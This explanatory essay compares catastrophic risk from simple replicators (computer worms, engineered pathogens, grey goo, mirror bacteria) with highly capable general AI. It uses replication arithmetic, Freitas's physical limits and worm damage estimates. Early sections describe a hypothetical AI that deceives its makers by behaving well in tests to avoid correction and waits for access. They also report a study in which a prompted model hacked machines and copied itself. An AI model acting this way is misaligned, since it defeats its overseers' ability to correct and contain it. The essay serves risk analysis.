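# Simple self-propagating systems and highly capable general AI: which is the greater catastrophic risk?

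## What is being compared, and what does it mean to rank one risk above the other?

The worst technological catastrophe could come from simple self-propagating systems or from highly capable general AI. The simple systems include computer worms, engineered viruses and hypothetical swarms of tiny machines, which spread by copying themselves without understanding what they do. Highly capable general AI would match or beat human experts at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about which deserves more worry, partly because they use "risk" to mean several different quantities.

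In 2017 a computer worm called NotPetya spread around the world and destroyed data on the machines it reached. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. NotPetya followed the instructions in its code and did no planning beyond them. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate the damage at roughly $10 billion.

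In a hypothetical case of highly capable general AI, a company trains a system that equals human experts at most intellectual tasks, including planning, but has aims the company did not intend. The system works out that the engineers would correct it if they noticed, so it behaves well in tests and waits until it has enough access to act. Only one copy ever exists, on the company's own computers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term "rogue AI" for the general problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than people, and discusses this kind of deception as part of it.

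### Two properties, four kinds of system

A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, whether it is a program, an organism or a machine. A simple self-propagating system is a replicator that spreads by fixed rules or narrow skills, without general intelligence. Examples include the NotPetya malware, a virus, and grey goo, the hypothetical spread of self-copying microscopic machines that consume living matter.

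Highly capable general AI is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual tasks, including planning. Superintelligence is general AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An AI, however capable, is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not intend.

These definitions separate how well a system copies itself from how generally capable it is. A system can have both properties or neither.

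| | Does not copy itself | Copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | An automatic nuclear launch device | A computer worm, an engineered virus, grey goo |
| **Highly capable and general** | An AI that plans against its makers from the one data centre where it runs | The same AI after it has obtained computers elsewhere and started copies there |

The launch device has neither property and could still start a nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains testimony about one such Soviet design, the "Dead Hand". Sensors would respond to the light, seismic shock or radiation of an incoming strike and launch command missiles, which would transmit launch orders to clusters of nuclear missiles. The witnesses disagree about whether the automatic version ever entered service. One general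 said that the Soviets judged such systems too dangerous and unreliable and halted development, while several others said that the trigger was in place, for activation only in a crisis. In either case the logic was simple, and the danger lay in the missiles it could launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence as of September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions, but expected AI to shape the information that reaches leaders.

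Autonomous replication means that an AI system, such as the self-copying general AI, obtains computing power and runs copies of itself there without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it similarly and adds that the replica must be complete and functional: the model's trained parameters, the application code and the software environment must all be transferred and work.

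Smaller models already do this under laboratory conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave one prompt to an open-weight model, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The model started on one of four machines spread over three continents, and the researchers had put known weaknesses in the other three. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, each of those three was running a working copy, and each copy had set up the next. An AI worm is a worm that uses a language model in this way to work out how to enter each new machine. The model in the experiment was small and falls short of "highly capable general AI" as defined here, so it belongs between the two rows of the table. The rows and columns are scales, and some of the hardest cases are in the middle.

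### What "unintended" adds

People often describe the simple systems as unintended. That is a third property, independent of the other two. It covers both how the system got loose and whether anybody wanted the harm, which are separate questions.

A person can release a replicator on purpose or let it escape by accident. Either way, the harm can exceed what anyone intended. NotPetya's makers released it deliberately and, according to Halstead and Righetti, designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, yet it did severe collateral harm worldwide. A virus has no aims, and even a system that has them need not aim at harm. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question in the process.

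For AI, it also matters whether a person or the AI itself initiates the spread. Air and colleagues separate capability (whether a system can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it seeks to). Their experiment measured only capability, because the prompt told the model to spread. An AI worm launched by a person needs only the capability, while an AI that escapes on its own initiative also needs the propensity.

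Published classifications of AI risk divide the causes slightly differently. Hendrycks and colleagues sort them into intentional, structural (competition pushes people into unsafe choices), accidental and internal to the AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and they warn that most real cases will mix several causes. Bostrom makes the same point about self-copying machines, where an accident can result from a deliberate choice. In principle, engineers could make a fatal accident extremely improbable, for instance by having the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. But a military that builds such machines for war may accept a serious risk of accident, much as states with nuclear missiles on hair-trigger alert accept some risk of accidental war.

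### How copies multiply

While a replicator has plenty of room to spread, its numbers follow a simple formula:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

N0 is the number of copies at the start, t is the time elapsed, and d is the doubling time, which is how long the number of copies takes to double. A worm that starts on one computer and doubles every hour is on 1,024 computers after ten hours and about 16.8 million after a day. If it doubles every two hours, it is on 4,096 after a day. The formula stops holding when the copies run short of new machines, hosts or raw material, so it describes only the early part of an outbreak and can't predict the final size.

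It also takes for granted that the population is growing. Whether it grows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes before something removes it. Start with 100 copies and follow two replicators, one with a reproduction number of 1.5 and one with 0.9:

| Generation | New copies at 1.5 | New copies at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 90 |
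| 2 | 225 | 81 |
| 5 | 759 | 59 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 35 |

By the tenth generation, the faster replicator has produced about 17,100 copies, counting the original 100, and its growth is still speeding up. The slower one will never pass 1,000 in total, because the spread dies out when each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average.

This threshold is why defence against a simple replicator does not have to be perfect. If a software update or a vaccine protects a little over a third of the targets, a reproduction number of 1.5 falls below one and the outbreak shrinks. An outbreak can still be large when the number is below one. If somebody starts the 0.9 replicator on a million machines at once, it will reach ten million before it fades.

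A success rate per attempt is different from the reproduction number, though the two are easily confused. In one series of tests by Air and colleagues, copies at the third step of the chain succeeded in 6% of the runs in which they did not refuse the task. A copy with that rate would need to make at least 17 attempts before being removed to push the reproduction number above one, even against targets as weak as those in the laboratory.

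The reproduction number is a less useful guide for a general AI. An update stops a worm with fixed rules, but a system that can plan may look for another way in, so its past reproduction number is weak evidence of how it will spread in future. An AI that never leaves its data centre has no reproduction number, and any danger it poses comes from what it can work out and what people have connected it to.

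### Four meanings of "rank"

Suppose someone says that engineered viruses are a greater risk than misaligned AI. That could be a claim about any of four quantities.

One quantity to compare is the probability of a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity. Surveys often set the threshold at 10%. Grey and Segerie set it at roughly 10% of the world's people *affected*, and count the 1918 influenza, with its 50 to 100 million deaths, as a historical example. The influenza would not meet a 10% threshold that counted only deaths, because it killed between 3% and 6% of a world population of about 1.8 billion.

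The two risks can also be ranked by the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It differs from a global catastrophe in that humanity cannot recover from it. Either can happen suddenly or through damage that builds up slowly.

Expected damage is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. It therefore includes the many events too small to count as catastrophes. Halstead and Righetti use this measure when they express the risk from worms in dollars per year. A worm can score high on it with almost no chance of ending civilisation.

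The last quantity is how much good the next unit of effort would do. Bostrom includes part of this in the idea of seriousness, since he treats a risk as more serious, other things equal, if human action can change its probability by a lot. Some lesser risks are also cheap to counter, and Bostrom gives the example of searching for asteroids on a course towards Earth.

The ranking of two risks can change with the measure used. These numbers are invented only to show the arithmetic. Over some period, an engineered virus has a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe. One in 200 of those catastrophes ends in human extinction. In the others, the virus kills a fifth of the world's eight billion people and the rest recover. A misaligned general AI has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Half of that chance is extinction, and half is a permanent loss of human control in which nobody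 dies. Spending another billion dollars would cut the virus risk by a hundredth and the AI risk by a twentieth.

| Measure | Virus | AI | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a global catastrophe | 4% | 0.5% | Virus |
| Probability of an existential catastrophe | 0.02% | 1% | AI |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 65 million | 40 million | Virus |
| Expected deaths averted by the next billion dollars | 0.65 million | 2 million | AI |

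Two people could accept every figure in this table and still give opposite answers to the question of which risk is greater.

The expected-damage row is the least stable because it counts only people now alive. If we also count the future lives that each existential catastrophe would prevent, the order reverses once that number passes about 2.6 billion, less than a third of the present population. Anyone who gives future generations much weight will therefore get the same ranking from expected damage as from existential probability. Bostrom gives them such weight, and proposes as a rule of thumb that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster.

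The comparison in the bottom row is complicated because work on one risk can change the other. Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence before self-copying nanomachines could shorten the dangerous period before defences against the nanomachines are ready, but that developing nanomachines first would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence. If he is right, we can't score work on each risk separately.

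### Where the comparison came from

The comparison grew out of worries about nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) warned that self-copying machines built from molecules could outcompete living things, and Drexler calculated that they could do it fast. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a wide readership with *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share one amplifying factor, self-replication, because "one bot can become many" while a bomb goes off only once. Joy thought replication on computer networks was mostly a nuisance, because at worst it took down a network. Joy did not compare simple replicators with intelligent ones, and expected intelligent robots to copy themselves too. Two years later, Bostrom ranked them separately in a list of eleven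 ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, ordered roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of self-copying nanomachines came first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, a genetically engineered organism fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. Simple replicators therefore ranked both above and below general AI, depending partly on whether anyone meant to release them. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim. The list also covers only sudden extinction. Flawed superintelligence appears again in a separate list, of futures in which some advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible, so its fourth place does not show where it ranks among existential catastrophes as a whole.

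## Could self-replicating machines or organisms overrun the living world?

The main physical candidates are grey goo (self-copying machines that can operate in the wild), engineered pathogens, and mirror-image bacteria (made of mirror-image molecules). Only pathogens exist today, so the arguments about the other two rest on physics and biology rather than observed cases.

### How fast could grey goo grow?

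The fear of grey goo owes much to a calculation in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces at length. Drexler imagined a machine smaller than a cell, with robot arms that place atoms according to instructions on a coded tape. Its parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, which Drexler rounded up to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, about the pace of a fast enzyme, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes. Because each copy would also copy itself, the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds and reach about 69 billion (2^36) in ten hours. If only the original could make copies, it would have made 36 in that time. Drexler added that the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day.

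Drexler's calculation gives an upper bound. His machine floats in a bottle supplied with the right chemicals, and the doubling stops when they run out. Outside the bottle, the machine would first have to find raw materials and take them apart. The calculation also assumes that every copy works forever, while Freitas and Merkle think replicators would more likely wear out or suffer damage after making a finite number of copies. Crowding can also slow growth. If only the machines at the edge of a spreading patch can reach food, the population grows roughly with the square of the time, far slower than by repeated doubling.

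### Freitas's limits

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly self-replicating machines could consume the living world ("ecophagy"). Freitas started from assumptions that favored the machines. The smallest machine able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg, and 23% of that is carbon. If food were always within reach and nothing else slowed the copying, one machine's descendants would use up all that carbon in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

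Distance also gives some protection against a laboratory accident, but almost none against a deliberate release. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the globe from one starting point. Someone who scattered them over 10,000 sites would cut that to six hours, and a million sites would cut it to 40 minutes.

Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to sustain self-replicating nanomachines. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. The machines would therefore consume living matter, which supplies both carbon and fuel, rather than the planet's crust. Scarce elements would slow their replication further. Those designs used much more sulphur than organisms contain, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy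 take up to 41 times as long.

The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of nanomachines would give off about 100 megajoules, so the last doubling, which finishes off the living world, would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can only get rid of that heat by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. For a given ceiling on surface temperature, the shortest possible last doubling is

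t = E / (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17)

where t is in seconds, E is the heat released in joules and T is the temperature in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the power that the Earth radiates at that temperature, and the second is the power it absorbs from the Sun. With a warming of 4°C, the difference is about 10^16 watts, and dividing the heat by it gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. The table shows how that changes with the permitted warming and with the efficiency of the machines.

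| Warming | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 46 days | 1 hour |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas says the whole process would take 20 months at 4°C of warming, a level he put near the threshold for immediate detection. But that figure covers only the last doubling. By the paper's reasoning, the earlier doublings would together take about another 20 months under the same warming limit.

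The machines therefore face a trade-off between speed and concealment, because replicating quickly heats the planet and reveals them, while replicating slowly leaves time to respond. If they kept the warming to 19°C, heat would start to limit their replication when they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things, with 17 doublings and about seven months still to go. Very slow machines would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimated would mean removing between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year. Direct sampling of soil and water could still find them.

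How reassuring this is depends on which column of the table is right. Drexler argued that a process giving off only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram was possible in theory. Freitas replied that no known design came close, and that plants, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. His judgement about engineering is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a physical limit, and the difference between months and hours depends on whether he is right.

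An airborne version looks worse. Freitas considered machines that would feed on gases in the air, run on sunlight and multiply until they blotted out the Sun. They would dim it by 1% after 1.85 days, and the sky would be fully opaque about three and a half hours later. Freitas thought that better dust monitors could detect them much sooner. The proposed defence was a fleet of machines that can't copy themselves, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, to drag fine nets through the whole atmosphere. The fleet would require nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's, and early detection would help little unless people had already built it. But such an airborne machine may be impossible. It would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that anyone could build one, since most of the larger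 designs also need other elements. Freitas also thought it would be very difficult.

Freitas concluded that every scenario in the paper appeared to allow early detection. A machine able to consume all living things would take long, deliberate effort to develop, so it was highly unlikely to appear purely by accident. Freitas saw the highest near-term risk in simpler machines that consume one uniform material. In the paper's example, the material is tyre rubber and asphalt, and traffic would carry the machines from road to road. They would do enormous economic damage without destroying the living world.

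### Why build free-living replicators at all?

A grey goo accident could happen only if somebody first built machines able to live and multiply in the open. Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturers have no reason to do so. Drexler's summary of the paper, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), was that systems that don't copy themselves can manufacture things with molecular precision more simply and efficiently. Phoenix and Drexler had in mind a nanofactory, a fixed installation in which tiny machines assemble products. It can make the parts for a second factory, so capacity can still grow exponentially, but it can't move about or live off natural materials. If operators lost control of one, it would stop when its supplies ran out.

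Somebody could still build a free-living replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very hard and that few people would have a motive, but that governments should prohibit it anyway. They worried more that an army with nanofactories could produce new weapons quickly and cheaply. Such weapons would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract funding. Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from this kind of strategic competition.

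If they are right, the main danger from nanotechnology is war and arms races, and self-replication adds little to it. But their argument is about incentives, so it applies mostly to accidents. It applies less to a person who wants to destroy as much as possible, because an efficient factory that stays in place would be of no use to them.

### Would grey goo need a powerful AI?

One argument in online discussions of AI risk is that grey goo is really an AI safety problem. On this view, a self-copying machine would need a source of energy, a way to move and a blueprint of itself. It would also have to identify useful materials, dig them out, refine them, make parts and assemble them correctly. Each new environment presents different materials and obstacles, so a machine that spread everywhere would have to make complicated choices. It would also have to overcome people, who would fight back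 once they noticed it. A stupid machine would fail because anyone could pick it up and scrap it. Only a machine clever enough to outwit its opponents could wipe out humanity, and its intelligence would then be the real danger. Proponents also expect powerful AI to arrive before such machines, so they think AI deserves attention first.

Bacteria have found energy and materials in nearly every habitat on Earth without any capacity to plan. The fastest copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, about as quickly as the machine Drexler imagined, and Freitas estimates that there are about 5 × 10^30 bacteria in total. Evolution, rather than any intelligence of their own, gave them the abilities they need to spread. A human engineer could build the abilities a machine needs to spread into its design, as programmers already do with computer worms.

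Bacteria have not overrun the living world, partly because each species digests only certain foods and tolerates only certain temperatures and acidities. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, points out that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each one depends on the food web around it. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that replicators probably face a fundamental trade-off between how general they are and how fast they copy themselves. So a machine that eats everything, grows as fast as a bacterium and defeats an organised defence may well need something like intelligence.

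But a catastrophe doesn't require all of that. A replicator that lived on carbon dioxide, water and sunlight could starve everything else without eating any of it. The claim that it must outsmart people also assumes that they have time to respond and know how. A fixed strategy is enough if it works faster than the defence does, or if no defence exists. So the argument succeeds against the accidental, all-consuming goo of popular fiction and fails as a general rule about replicators. (A general AI might design replicators and use them as tools, but then the AI would be the thing to rank.)

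Natural enemies usually keep simple replicators such as bacteria in check. Viruses infect them, larger microbes eat them, competitors poison them, and immune systems kill them when they get into a body. A replicator that escaped most of these enemies would not be limited in the same way.

### Could a pathogen alone cause extinction?

Pathogens are the strongest existing example of simple replicators that kill large numbers of people. The cells a virus infects supply the energy, materials and machinery for copying it, and its hosts carry it around the world. Deadly pathogens can also arise without human design, as the 1918 influenza did.

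In gain-of-function research, scientists alter infectious agents in ways that can make them more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes the purpose as predicting how viruses will evolve and preparing vaccines and other countermeasures. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to do harm, and an altered agent could escape from even a careful laboratory. An engineered pathogen could therefore plausibly be worse than any in recorded history, though it is less clear whether one could kill everyone.

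The textbook model of an epidemic gives a useful first answer. Suppose that nobody is immune, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that contacts become rarer as people die. If R is the reproduction number at the start, the share of people who never catch the disease, s, satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s))

Some people escape because the epidemic removes hosts, which eventually pushes the reproduction number below one. The table applies the formula to a population of eight billion and assumes the worst case, that the disease kills everyone who catches it.

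| Reproduction number at the start | Share never infected | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 3.3 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 6 | 0.25% | 20 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |

Every row describes a catastrophe worse than any in history, but some people survive in each. The disease in the last row is about as contagious as measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. More people would probably survive in reality than in the model, because some live on islands or in remote settlements, people hide when they hear of a plague, and diseases rarely kill everyone they infect.

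Still, the result depends on the model's assumptions. If survivors kept meeting as many people as before, perhaps because they gathered in the remaining towns, an invariably fatal disease could kill everyone in the same model. Several pathogens released together could infect people whom one would have missed. The few who remained might also be too scattered to recover, which would be an existential catastrophe even though they were never infected. The model also assumes that the disease lives only in people. If it survived in animals, soil or water too, anyone who came out of hiding could catch it even after the human epidemic had ended.

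An ordinary pathogen that spreads from person to person could therefore cause a global catastrophe much more easily than human extinction. To kill everyone, it would need some other advantage, most obviously a permanent reservoir outside humans.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could have such a reservoir. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. On its own it would work as well as an ordinary bacterium, but it would interact very differently with other life, because organisms recognise, attack and digest one another with molecules whose shapes have to fit.

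*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) describes how mirror bacteria could cause serious harm. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and leaks in the gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Many immune defences depend on binding molecules of a particular handedness, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria or miss them altogether. The bacteria could then multiply inside the body and perhaps kill the host. They wouldn't need special adaptations to infect humans, and other animals and, as far as anyone can tell, plants would have the same weakness. Outside the body, natural viruses could not infect them, many predators might be unable to digest them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work. Mirror bacteria could therefore persist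 in the environment, evolve there and infect people repeatedly.

This removes the limit on spread that leaves survivors in the epidemic model. Infection would no longer depend on person-to-person spread, so it would not die out when people became scarce.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that prepares fragments for display to the immune system, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies. This supports the claim about weakened immunity at the level of molecules. No mirror bacterium exists to test, and Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody should make one to find out, so claims about what would happen in a living animal or a forest are inferences. They write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and their article gives no probability.

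The warning is somewhat more credible because of who made it. Most of its 38 authors began as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, many researchers who had attended an earlier meeting on the subject had changed their minds by 2024. Scientists seldom campaign against their own projects, but their change of mind doesn't replace experimental evidence.

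The most serious biological objection to mirror bacteria spreading is that they might lack food. Much of what bacteria eat has a handedness, and mirror bacteria could not easily use the wrong kind. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that suitable nutrients are relatively scarce, but that a lack of natural predators might let the population expand anyway. Scarce food would lower the reproduction number because each bacterium would divide less often, while the lack of predators would raise it because fewer would die before dividing. Which effect is larger may differ between a pond, a field and a human body. Adamala and colleagues think that nutrients without any handedness are plentiful enough for growth in many environments, including inside potential hosts.

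Mirror life cannot evolve from existing life, because evolution moves in small steps and would have to reverse every major molecule at once. If no laboratory makes it, the risk is zero, whereas pandemics can also arise naturally. Making it would be far more complex than any biological engineering so far. *The story of mirror life* (2025) quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, who co-wrote the warning, as saying it is "probably quite some ways" off, and gives estimates of between 10 and 50 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala says that the remaining steps could already be listed and do not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen.

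The *Science* article does not predict human extinction, even in its worst scenario. The longer technical report behind it, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, warns that mirror bacteria could drive vulnerable species to extinction and that losing important ones could disrupt whole ecosystems. Countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would be very unlikely to stop the spread, since nobody could deploy them across the entire planet, but they might offer limited or local protection. That would do little for forests and wild animals, but a few well-protected communities would be enough to prevent human extinction. These communities would have to keep their food, water and air free of the bacteria indefinitely, perhaps while the ecosystems around them failed. Among simple replicators that people could plausibly build this century, mirror bacteria come closest to an existential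 threat, but the step from mass death to human extinction remains conjecture.

### Can anyone stop it in time?

Freitas planned to counter grey goo by watching for it and responding. Mirror bacteria would give off no telltale heat early on, and a response might come too late. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs before then.

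Adamala and colleagues argue that safer designs would not solve the problem. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a substance that exists only in the laboratory, the biological counterpart of the safeguard Bostrom suggested for nanomachines. But evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, and someone else could remove it once the hard work of creating the bacteria was done. They oppose creating any mirror bacteria, even contained ones, and would also stop work on certain precursors. They propose no new limits on making individual medicinal mirror molecules, which do not copy themselves.

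The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research. Clemson University (2026), in guidance to its researchers, notes that the definition explicitly includes creating "mirror organisms". The ban does not cover privately funded research, but CIDRAP reports that a working group is to consider what to do about it. CIDRAP also reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

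No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage. The Biologist reports that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues are more concerned, because some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. They think people might go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their own containment, or imagine that they could control mirror life as a weapon. They recommend that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and that it start by building an agreement with China that others can join.

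## How much harm can a computer worm do?

People have been releasing computer worms for almost forty years, but nobody has built grey goo or a mirror bacterium. Worms are therefore the only kind of artificial replicator with a record of damage.

### Four worms and what limited them

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm in 1988 that spread much further than he intended. He let it copy itself onto some computers that already had it, and the copies piled up until the machines slowed to a halt. It reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. It contained no code to destroy data and ran on only a few kinds of machine, and administrators worked out how to remove it within days. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* counts it among the disasters that showed the need for internet security laws.

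Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It reached at least 75,000 machines. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks it used to spread. Slammer knocked many sites offline, but it had no code to destroy data and could infect only machines with certain Microsoft database software.

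WannaCry and NotPetya destroyed data. Both used attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. North Korea apparently released WannaCry that May to raise money. The worm encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with the number of infections doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. But each copy first looked up a meaningless web address, and encrypted files only if it found no live page there. A security researcher registered the address for a small fee, and new encryption almost stopped. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack, and it protected everyone who had installed it.

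Russian hackers released the NotPetya worm in June 2017 through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It spread inside an organisation's network but not from one network to another, so it left Ukraine mainly through international companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one crucial server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived. NotPetya infected perhaps 670,000 computers, three quarters of them in Ukraine, although that total is based on one anonymous expert's estimate.

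Design features such as harmless contents, an off switch or a restricted target did much to limit the damage from these worms, so the worms are weak evidence of what a more careful or more malicious author could do.

### What the damage cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and think these may be the costliest cyberattacks ever. Published figures for some older worms exceed $60 billion, but nobody has shown how they were calculated, and Halstead and Righetti suspect that many are at least ten times too high.

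Their NotPetya figure relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the losses of eight firms outside Ukraine ($1.8 billion) and compared those firms' customers with similar companies that had escaped the attack. The customers lost a further $7.3 billion. The result could overstate the loss to society, because rivals picked up some of the business, or understate it, because the study left out governments and every company in Ukraine. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its output, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

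The WannaCry figure is less certain. Halstead and Righetti started with a study by Ghafur and colleagues, which found losses of about £6 million at English hospitals, and scaled those losses up to the whole health service and then to the world. They have little confidence in the result. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, the total would have been $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less harm to each machine.

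They then asked what the two worms could have done in 2017 without their built-in limits.

| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours, and nobody has the fix | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores the defenders' response |
| NotPetya costs every country 0.5% of its output | $408 billion | Depends on one minister's unverified claim |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $50 billion | Counts only replacement |
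| The insurer Lloyd's imagines a global ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion | Does not fully explain its calculations |

(For the replacement cost, Halstead and Righetti print $25 billion, but their own inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, give $50 billion.)

The largest figures are probably too high. Defenders would disconnect machines as the news spread, and a worm finds new targets more slowly once it has infected a third to a half of the vulnerable computers. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close. Halstead and Righetti estimate damage on the order of $100 billion for a worst-case version of either worm, or about an eighth of one per cent of world output in 2017.

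One rough upper bound on the damage from a worm released today is $150 billion. Even matching the 2017 worst case would be harder now, because modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting many others.

### One rare skill

Halstead and Righetti conclude that most people who would like to release a destructive worm lack one skill, the ability to develop what they call an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to take control of a computer. An elite exploit works over a network against more than ten million machines, gains at least administrator privileges, and needs no mistake or click from the victim.

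The history of worms supports this conclusion. One dataset lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen appeared before 2005, many apparently the work of lone hackers. Email filters and automatic updates then blocked the easy ways for worms to spread. Since 2009 there have been only two, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both came within eleven weeks of the NSA leak. Prices also support the conclusion. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

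But the leak also shows that building a worm on this scale is difficult even for hackers who have the exploit. Any hacker could have used the tools once they were public, yet only two governments produced such worms before most users had installed the fix. Even WannaCry, which state hackers wrote, was full of errors.

To turn these judgements into a risk estimate, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes. For each class they multiply the chance that it can make a worm by the chance that at least one member would release it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then

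P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5)

where p1 to p5 are the results for the five classes. Multiplying P by the damage gives the expected yearly loss from the first major worm. The table applies the method to their central estimates.

| Attacker | Can develop the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
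| Lone professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

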